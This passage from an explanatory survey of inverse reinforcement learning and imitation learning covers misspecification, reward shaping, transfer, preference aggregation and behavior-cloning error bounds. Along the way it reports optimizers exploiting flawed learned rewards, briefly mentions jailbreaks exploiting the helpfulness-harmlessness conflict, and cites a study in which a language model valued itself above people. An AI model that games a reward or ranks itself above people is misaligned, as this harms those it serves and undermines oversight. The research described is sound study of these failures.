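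Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. They then inferred the pad's position with a series of models, starting with near-optimal play and mixing in more and more of the human policy. The inferred position steadily improved, and no small error in the model caused a very large error in the estimate. This is good evidence that moving toward the right model helps, but it doesn't show that anyone could find that model, because each improvement came from mixing in more of the policy already treated as true.

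### What the worst cases mean in practice

Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so a model fails if there is even one bad pair of rewards. Their theorems don't establish how common such pairs are. They acknowledge this and suggest that a guarantee might still be possible if the true reward is probably simple and the fitting method is biased toward simple rewards. In the side-room example, such a method would choose 1, 0 and 0 over 1, −178 and 200. Favoring simple rewards did little to avoid the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it can help more when the analyst already knows roughly how the agent plans.

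Limiting the size of rewards also helps. If no reward in the example could exceed 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse a preference of 1. The effect of a wrong model depends on how large the resulting error in value can be compared with the true difference in value between the options.

Some real decisions do resemble large loans, though. Someone who studies for a degree or saves for retirement gives up a lot now for a large benefit later, and the sacrifice and the benefit may nearly cancel out. An analyst with reasonable assumptions who slightly misjudges that person's patience could then be wrong about whether the person thinks the choice is worthwhile. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

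A sensible precaution is to recompute a fitted reward's recommendations with every plausible discount factor. The reward with the hidden loan would fail this check, since its recommendations change between discount factors of 0.89 and 0.90. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because if the person's own rewards contain a large loan that the fit has missed, the fitted reward may lead to the same wrong recommendation at every discount factor. Skalse and Abate also recommend inspecting fitted rewards closely, combining behavior with other sources of data, and using planning methods that allow for a faulty reward.

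### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

An analyst who correctly models people's mistakes may learn more from those mistakes than from perfect behavior. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give a mathematical reason. Suppose option A is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 more than option B to an agent, and the analyst wants to know which. A perfectly rational agent always chooses A, so its choices don't reveal the size of the difference. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 chooses A 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, so with enough observations the analyst can tell the cases apart.

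Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, shortsightedness and overconfidence about controlling random events. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so an inferred reward couldn't be checked against it. In 20 randomly generated environments, seven of the eight kinds of agent could reveal more about their reward than a rational agent did, given the right degree of irrationality and enough data. The exception was an agent that weighed losses and gains differently.

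The same was true in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the analyst had four candidate rewards to choose from. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards. More shortsighted drivers also merged, unless the reward put a high weight on speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Normalized return when a machine optimized an inferred reward |
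|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.856 |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than a guess. The last column uses a different inference method, but it also favors the shortsighted drivers.

The advantage disappears if the analyst mistakes a systematic bias for random noise. In one grid, a shortsighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one farther away. An analyst using the Boltzmann rule infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. In some of the simulations, this kind of error made the analyst's estimate worse than the original guess.

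The model doesn't have to be exact, however. In many cases, Chan and colleagues did better by assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength than by using the Boltzmann rule. They also did better when they confused two types of shortsightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply. These results seem to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the analyst in the simulations chose from a short list of rewards. In the random environments, three states could each have one of four values, and none of the 64 resulting candidates left room for a case like an enormous loan.

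Someone still has to identify the right type of bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that wrongly attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

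This is why they had a neural network learn the bias from demonstrations. When they knew the rewards on some maps, they trained the network on those maps, froze it, and then adjusted the rewards on the other maps until the network reproduced the demonstrator's behavior. When they instead assumed a nearly optimal demonstrator, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted both the network and the rewards to fit the demonstrations. Starting from optimal planning made the mirror-image explanation unlikely.

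Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but replacing exact planning with a neural network hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that a slightly wrong model with exact planning was usually the better choice, and that researchers would need to combine data with what they know about human biases. Chan and colleagues, who planned exactly, found larger gains and took them as a sign of how much a good model of irrationality could help.

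Shah later became more sympathetic to the simple model. In an interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, he mostly agreed that the Boltzmann rule is a reasonable choice, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher probability. He still expected it to treat systematic mistakes as things people want.

### One reward for many raters

When many people supply the data, a model can be wrong even if no one makes a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. This may be who the rater is, what instructions they had, or what day it was.

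They describe a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they would rather read about the Pell Grant, American financial aid for students from low-income families, or something else. Suppose 80% of users are well off and value the Pell Grant information 1 less than the alternative, while the other 20% value it 50 more. On average, the information is worth 9.2 more than the alternative. But the comparisons record only which answer each user prefers, not how much it matters to them. The Pell Grant information wins only 20% of comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks it lower and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

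With more options, the fitted reward ranks them by their average share of wins against all the others, a measure election theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fit always produces this ranking if every pair is equally common in the data and the model can give each option any score. In the A-B-C example, the fitted order matched the order of total wins, 110, 100 and 90.

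The ranking of two options can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70%. The fitted reward puts B first, although most raters prefer A to both B and C. Without C in the data, A would have come first.

This gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who want A claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would be 50%, so A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people could lie in this way to influence a deployed chatbot.

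As a partial remedy, they train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The predicted ranges identified answers on which the two goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training, exploit that conflict. Penalizing answers with a wide range of scores made the reward model much less likely to favor the answers that jailbreaks produce. Developers can use a wide range to detect disagreement that an ordinary reward model would hide, but they still have to decide whose judgment to follow.

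### What poor demonstrators can still establish

Instead of describing people's mistakes, an analyst can simply put a limit on how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of demonstrators who may all be bad at the task. For each demonstrator k, the analyst states a number εₖ and keeps every reward r for which

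(return of the best policy under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ

The set contains only the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, and it never removes the true reward as long as the stated limits are correct.

Usually many rewards satisfy the limits, including one that gives everything the same value. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the one that most favors the demonstrators, on average, over some baseline policy known to be worse. In an invented example, three people each perform the same three tasks, and each gets a different task right and makes the common mistake on the other two. Two of the three people make the mistake on every task, so a method that rewards frequent behavior will learn the mistakes. The limits alone don't prevent this. If a correct answer is worth 1, each person falls short by 2, so the limits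 must be at least 2. The opposite reward, which gives 1 for each mistake, also satisfies these limits, because each person falls short by only 1 under it. But a baseline that makes all three mistakes scores worse than the demonstrators under the true reward and better than them under the opposite one, so the comparison selects the true reward.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts. They compared it with a version of maximum entropy IRL, and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the recovered reward, so that 0 is a perfect score:

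| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator comes close to optimal, and maximum entropy learns almost nothing from the extra 19 demonstrators. The feasible set improves because the demonstrators know different things. A test with a language model gave a similar but weaker result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The reward fitted by the new method ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one in 75% of comparisons. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

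The method depends on the limits being true. If an analyst overestimates how good a demonstrator is, the test may reject the true reward, and the remaining rewards may show no sign of the error. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on other data. The method doesn't need a model of people's mistakes, but the analyst still needs the discount factor and the dynamics to calculate what the best policy would have earned. An error in either can still let in a reward with a hidden loan.

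## Does a fitted reward work in new environments?

An analyst can fit a reward that fails when the environment changes, even with unlimited demonstrations and knowledge of the agent's discount factor, environment and way of choosing. This is a problem for defenders of fitting, because one of their main arguments is that a fitted reward transfers to new environments, as in the example of the hiker and the icy path.

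### How a reward can depend on the old environment

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen, where the robot collects a reward of 10, and the right door leads to an empty storeroom. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 0. We then apply potential shaping, which leaves an agent's decisions unchanged, and set Φ to the value of each place: 9 for the corridor, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the storeroom.

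| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the left door | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Taking the right door | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Being in the kitchen | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Being in the storeroom | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, going left is better by 9, so the robot's behavior fits them equally well. Then a builder swaps the two rooms. Under the true reward, the robot should now go right. Under the shaped reward, the right door still gives −9 and neither room gives any reward, so a machine that plans with it goes left and ends up in the storeroom. This happens because the kitchen's value in the shaped reward is attached to the door that used to lead there.

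Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a reason IRL often fails to transfer. They proved that the problem disappears if the true reward and the fitted reward both depend only on the state the agent is in. Such a reward has a single number for the corridor, so it can't penalize the right door without penalizing the left door equally. It can explain why the robot goes left only by making the kitchen worth more than the storeroom. Their proof assumes that chains of such choices connect all the environment's states, and it shows that the fitted reward equals the true one plus a constant. They also proved that when the true reward depends only on the state, any fitted reward that leads to the right behavior under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state.

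Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's moves from a learner's, while the learner tries to fool the classifier. The classifier scores a move from s to s′ with

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb whatever part of the score depends on the old environment. After training, the analyst discards h and keeps g as the reward.

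In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrator went around a wall on the left, and then the researchers moved the wall so that the only way through was on the right. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" had learned to run forward, and the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, with higher scores better:

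| What the new policy used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| A policy copied from the demonstrator | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Fitted reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Fitted reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant turned its body around and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. The copied policy didn't move forward at all. This is good evidence that a fitted reward can transfer where imitation fails, although the ant trained on the fitted reward earned less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward. The second and third rows of the table used the same demonstrations. Their results differed because of an assumption about the form of the reward, which the demonstrations could not confirm.

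Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can hurt performance when that assumption is wrong or too restrictive. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one when training and testing conditions were the same. People often care about actions as well as states, for example because some actions take more effort.

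*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) applies a similar idea to ants with different pairs of disabled legs. The legs move differently, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso can carry over to an ant with another pair disabled. This approach also requires someone to know which features will stay the same.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

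A fitted reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. Reward learning from comparisons usually alternates between improving a policy and collecting judgments of its latest behavior, so the reward and the policy develop together. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and used it to train a second policy from scratch. If the reward had described the task correctly, the second policy should have done about as well as the first.

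In the half-cheetah experiments, the first policy trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps, with the same number of comparisons each time. Longer training improved that policy but made the reward worse at training a new one, so judging the reward by the policy trained alongside it would have led to choosing the wrong version.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that this comes from the data. When the first policy trains for longer, it soon runs well most of the time, so most of the comparisons are between good runs and better ones. A new policy begins by flailing, which is off-distribution for the reward, so the reward contains little information about how to get from flailing to running.

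The cause was clearer in a simpler world of two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The first policy rarely went outside, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and the neural network sometimes gave outside squares a higher reward than any inside square. Some new policies did much better than the first one, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained networks fixed the problem, because the networks rarely made the same error in the same place. Every new policy then did at least as well as the corresponding first policy. The first policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

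The judgments in these experiments came from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so misspecification can't have caused the failures, and gaps in the data were enough to produce them. But the tasks were simple, and in the small worlds, training the first policy for longer did not noticeably increase the failures. McKinney and colleagues don't claim that averaging networks would work as well on larger problems.

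A later test gave better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct faulty rewards for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in all three tasks. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training went on for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it makes a fitted reward less useful, because one reason to keep a reward is to give it to a stronger optimizer later.

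### Features that only go along with success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, started with conditions that should have favored the fit. They gave a network 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, along with every measurement it needed to work out the true reward. They then checked how well the fitted reward predicted comparisons it had not seen, and how often a policy trained on it succeeded:

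| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the policy trained on the fitted reward scored 277 under that reward, and the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124 under it. The optimizer had found what the fitted reward favored, so poor optimization didn't cause the failure.

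For the feeding robot, let y be the position of the spoon in centimeters, with 0 at the mouth and positive numbers in front of the face. A good reward would be something like −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. But nearly all of the recorded attempts approached from the front, where −|y| and −y are the same, and the network learned something close to −y. Both rewards are higher 5 cm in front of the mouth than 10 cm in front. At 10 cm behind the mouth, −|y| gives −10, but −y gives +10, which is more than the 0 it gives at the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

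In the reaching task, the fitted reward correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm that touched the target. But it also rewarded a joint's speed, so it gave a very high score to an arm that folded up and then spun fast. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the network's input, the robot did far better, though accuracy on new comparisons improved only slightly. In some of their other experiments, a more accurate reward produced a worse policy, and some rewards with more than 99% accuracy still failed.

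Accuracy figures like these are averages over the kinds of behavior in the data. They put no limit on the reward for a behavior missing from the data, such as spinning, and an optimizer will find that behavior if the reward is high enough. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and asking for new judgments as the policy changes.

### Using the differences between demonstrators

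Removing misleading features by hand requires knowing which ones they are. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) presents a method meant to find them automatically by comparing demonstrators who share a goal but have different habits.

Suppose two groups of commuters walk to the same station, one through a park and the other along the main street. If an analyst pools their walks and most of them belong to the first group, being in the park will look like part of the goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues keep the groups apart and add a penalty for each group e:

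penalty(e) = ‖ average features of group e's walks − average features the fitted reward predicts ‖²

Everyone in the first group passes through the park and nobody in the second does, so no single prediction can match both. A prediction of 50%, for example, is off by 50 percentage points for each group. Everyone in both groups reaches the station, so a prediction of 100% matches both. Because the network learns its own features, the penalty pushes it to drop the park and keep the station. This relies on causal invariance, the idea that real causes of success should have the same effect in every group, whereas accidental correlations will vary.

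They tested the penalty on simulated robots. After fitting a reward, they altered the robots' body mass and trained new policies from scratch. The table gives true reward for ordinary adversarial IRL, for a version with a standard penalty on rewards that change abruptly between similar situations, and for the version with the invariance penalty:

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
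|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Without a penalty, the fitted reward was nearly useless for the walker and the hopper. With the invariance penalty, it worked on all five robots, though the ant averaged only 1,880, compared with 3,168 for its demonstrators. The evidence for causal invariance in particular is weaker, because the smoothness penalty did about as well on two of the robots and scores varied a lot between runs. With the invariance penalty, for example, the ant's scores had a standard deviation of 935.

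Ovinnikov and colleagues also tried several penalty strengths and chose one separately for each robot, which they name as the method's main limitation. In a real application nobody would know the true reward, so nobody could tell which strength works best in the new environment. The method also can't remove a habit that all the demonstrators share. If both groups of commuters bought coffee on the way to the station, the fitted reward would include buying coffee as well as reaching the station.

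### Averaging every compatible reward

A machine may have only the demonstrations and no information about which features matter. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most methods choose more or less arbitrarily among the rewards compatible with the demonstrations, with no guarantee that the choice is right. A machine could instead prepare for the worst compatible reward, but this can be too cautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli propose minimizing the average regret over all compatible rewards within certain bounds.

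This is simpler than it sounds. In the regret under a reward r, max Jᵣ − Jᵣ(π), the first term doesn't depend on which policy the machine picks. Because expected return is a sum of rewards, the average of Jᵣ(π) over many rewards equals the return of π under the average reward r̄. So

average regret of π = (a fixed number) − J(π), with J measured in r̄

The machine can therefore plan once, using the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid.

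The average depends on which rewards count and how much. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but they proved that it can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the demonstrator. They chose bounds that remove this bias, and the average then has a short formula, which varies with the behavioral model:

| Assumed behavioral model | Average reward for action a in state s |
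|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes a, 0 if not |
| Maximum entropy | log π(a ∣ s) |
| Boltzmann rule | log π(a ∣ s) − log π(most likely action ∣ s) |

The first reward is the one from Armstrong and Mindermann's table under which a person wants to do exactly what she does. The second is the kind that Fu and colleagues had warned would not transfer. Averaging produces these rewards because compatible rewards differ from each other by shaping, and for every shaping function Φ within the bounds, −Φ is also within them, so the two cancel out. Whatever the rewards imply about the value of particular places disappears from the average, which reflects only what the demonstrator did.

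In the building with the swapped rooms, the left door leads to the storeroom and the right door to the kitchen. The first formula gives the robot 1 for going left, as the demonstrator did, and 0 for going right. In the kitchen, the robot earns 1 for each step in which it repeats what the demonstrator did there. In the storeroom, which the demonstrator never entered, it earns ½ per step because there are two possible actions. If the robot spends one step in the room, going left is worth 1 + 0.9 × ½ = 1.45 and going right is worth 0.9, so it goes left. If it spends three steps there, going left is worth 2.22 and going right is worth 2.44, so it goes right. It then reaches the kitchen because it can repeat more of the demonstration there, and the kitchen's true value of 10 doesn't affect the choice.

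Lazzati and Metelli found the same pattern in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. The new environment reversed the directions, so the action for left moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions, much like a policy designed to copy how often the demonstrator took each action in each place. The simulations compared behaviors with each other, so they don't establish how much true reward the method would earn.

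Estimating the average reward takes little data. Suppose an optimal demonstrator visits 50 states and has at least a 10% chance of visiting each of them during any one demonstration. If the demonstrations are long enough, 70 of them are enough to recover the average reward exactly with 95% confidence. In the original environment, planning with the average reward is also optimal under the true reward, as long as the behavioral model is correct. In other environments, it only minimizes average regret for someone with no other information. The successful transfers in the maze and on the ant relied on the additional information that the reward depended only on states.

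### Predicting how people value lotteries

Economists face a version of the same problem when they fit a model of risk-taking to one group of people and use it to predict another group's choices. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues collected data on 44 groups from 14 earlier papers for *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2025), with an average of about 2,750 answers per group. Each answer was the guaranteed amount of money that a person found as attractive as a lottery with two possible prizes.

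The researchers compared two economic models with two general-purpose machine learning methods. Their version of expected utility theory has one parameter for aversion to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has up to four parameters, which also account for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities. The machine learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which bases its predictions on the answers to similar lotteries.

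When the training and test data came from the same group, both machine learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but by a small margin. On average, prospect theory's prediction error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

When Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, the ranking reversed, and the economic models generally predicted better than the machine learning methods. For each method, they calculated a range that should contain the error for a new pair of groups 86% of the time. The ranges overlapped, so the economic models weren't more accurate in every case, but the upper ends were about twice as high for the machine learning methods. The random forest's error was sometimes much larger than prospect theory's and rarely much smaller.

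The machine learning methods seem to have had trouble with new lotteries, rather than having learned quirks of the first group of people. For one of the papers, people in 30 countries had answered questions about nearly the same 28 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues transferred predictions between those countries, the machine learning methods and the economic models had almost the same errors. When they instead trained on one lottery and tested on a different one, the economic models did much better.

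In one illustration, people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on this single answer predicts $3 for every lottery, whereas expected utility theory uses the answer to estimate how much people dislike risk. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. Their predictions differ for a lottery that has a 10% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays $10, which people value at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, while the decision tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

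The real data contain similar cases. Three of the groups had answered questions about only one pair of prizes, with varying probabilities. When one of these groups was used for training, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap, as expected if the methods had lacked variety in their training examples.

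This is the best evidence from real people for Ng and Russell's argument, because a compact description of what people want carried over to new questions better than a flexible summary of their answers. It also matters for choosing a model, since checking predictions within one group would usually have favored the method that transferred worse.

But Andrews and colleagues measured prediction and did not optimize anything. Their tests used lotteries written by experimenters, whereas a machine investing money to maximize a fitted utility function would search for the options with the highest fitted utility, including ones unlike any lottery in the data. The rewards in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments predicted new comparisons very well and failed only when an optimizer searched for high scores.

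### Utility functions for language models

Researchers have also begun to treat language models as agents with preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many different pairs. To allow for inconsistent answers, they repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

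They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, unrelated to the Φ used for shaping. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the model describes them with 1,000 numbers. To reduce the number of questions, a program selected the pairs that would be most informative.

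More capable models had more consistent preferences. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the fitted utilities on choices left out of the fit, and a utility function represented larger models' preferences better. They conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of the values are disturbing, as when a model valued itself above people.

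However, the held-out choices involved the same 500 outcomes and the same form of question as the choices used for the fit. They are a good test of whether one set of numbers can summarize a model's answers, but a weaker test of whether those numbers describe something that also guides the model in other situations.

Averaging over the two orders of the options adds to this uncertainty. A model that always picks whichever option comes first would average 50% for every pair, and the fit would describe it as indifferent between all outcomes. If a model picks x over y 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points for each order. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison, so this problem shrinks as models improve. Completely rewording the question is a harder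 test of the utilities than swapping the two options.

Predicting what a model will do from what it says it prefers is even harder. Mazeika and colleagues mainly used stated preferences, meaning answers to direct questions, and people's stated preferences often predict their behavior poorly. In experiments by Abels and colleagues, language models' play in one game predicted their play in another better than their answers to questionnaires did. Those models were playing assigned roles, so the result may not apply to any default preferences they have. But it suggests that a utility function meant to predict a model's actions should be fitted to its actions, in situations as close as possible to the ones that matter.

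## Does copying behavior fail less badly?

Imitation learning avoids choosing among rewards. Its usual method, behavior cloning, trains a network to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded state. A perfect copy of the A-B-C agent would keep the cycle that a fitted reward discards. Like a quantilizer with q = 1, it would do as much good and harm as the agent.

Real copies of behavior are imperfect, but one argument for them is that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation will only blunder, whereas an optimizer with a wrong reward may skillfully pursue the wrong goal. The evidence only partly supports this.

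### How small copying errors add up

Suppose an imitator has learned to drive along a road and makes a mistake at one step in 1,000. A mistake takes it off the road, where no demonstration ever went, so it stays off the road for the rest of the trip at a cost of 1 per step. If the trip has T steps and the error rate is ε, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and that mistake costs T − t + 1. Adding up over all steps gives

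expected cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1) / 2

The average number of steps lost therefore grows roughly with the square of the trip's length. A 100-step trip loses 4.9 steps on average and a 200-step trip loses 18.8, almost four times as many. If each mistake lost only one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell proved that the extra cost is at most T²ε in any task where no step costs more than 1. Here T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in states the demonstrator visits, which a developer measures by testing on held-out demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, while the demonstrator labels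 each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the process repeats.

For a policy with error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver can get back on the road within three steps, u is about 3. With the same error rate of one in 1,000, the extra cost is then at most 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200. If leaving the road means going over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic penalty returns.

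Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy that copied a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the copied policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the demonstrator always jumped from farther away. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words letter by letter, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, a wrong letter affects only one small part of the input for the next guess.

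### When longer tasks are not harder to copy

The quadratic penalty is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed behavior cloning with the log loss, which penalizes the imitator by −log of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. This is already the standard way to train language models. They proved that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

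shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × log(2N / δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of R with 95% confidence. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, so doubling the length doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

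The proof counts whole trips instead of steps. If the imitator departs from the demonstrator on 2% of trips, it can lose at most 2% of R, however early the departures come. Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, so longer trips are more likely to contain a mistake. Foster and colleagues showed that the share of trips with a mistake need not grow with trip length when a single rule covers every step. They also proved that, in that case, asking the demonstrator extra questions brings no general improvement.

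Their result assumes that the true policy is among the candidates. If each step requires its own rule, the quadratic penalty can return, and DAgger can help. When a task doubles in length, keeping the total loss fixed requires about twice as many demonstrations from a predictable demonstrator, but may require four times as many from an erratic one. People often choose differently in the same situation, so the erratic case applies to many inconsistent agents.

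Foster and colleagues found little or no effect of task length when they copied trained agents in a walking simulation and an Atari game. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong effect in tasks where the learner sees only part of the situation. It suggests that the main cause is misspecification (no available policy matches the demonstrator) rather than too little data. So copying still needs a model that can represent what people do, even though it doesn't need one of how they pursue their goals.

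Copying is also difficult for robots because steering angles and joint movements vary continuously, so an imitator never matches them exactly. If an error doubles at every step, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits Simchowitz and colleagues with showing that no change to the learning procedure can rule out such exponential growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that committing to several actions at a time can reduce this growth. Copying still often works in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, cites tasks that robots learned from human demonstrations after the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison had failed.

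### Copying the wrong cause

More information can make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Both receive images of the windshield, but the first also receives images of the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the demonstrator's braking well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes.

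They found evidence of the same problem in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One imitator received a record of the car's recent path, and the other did not:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
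| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the imitator that predicted better drove about half as far. This is probably because a car's recent path reveals the driver's previous action, which usually resembles the next one, so an imitator can predict well by repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a demonstrator waits at a red light for 99 steps and drives off on the hundredth. An imitator that always repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time but never drives off.

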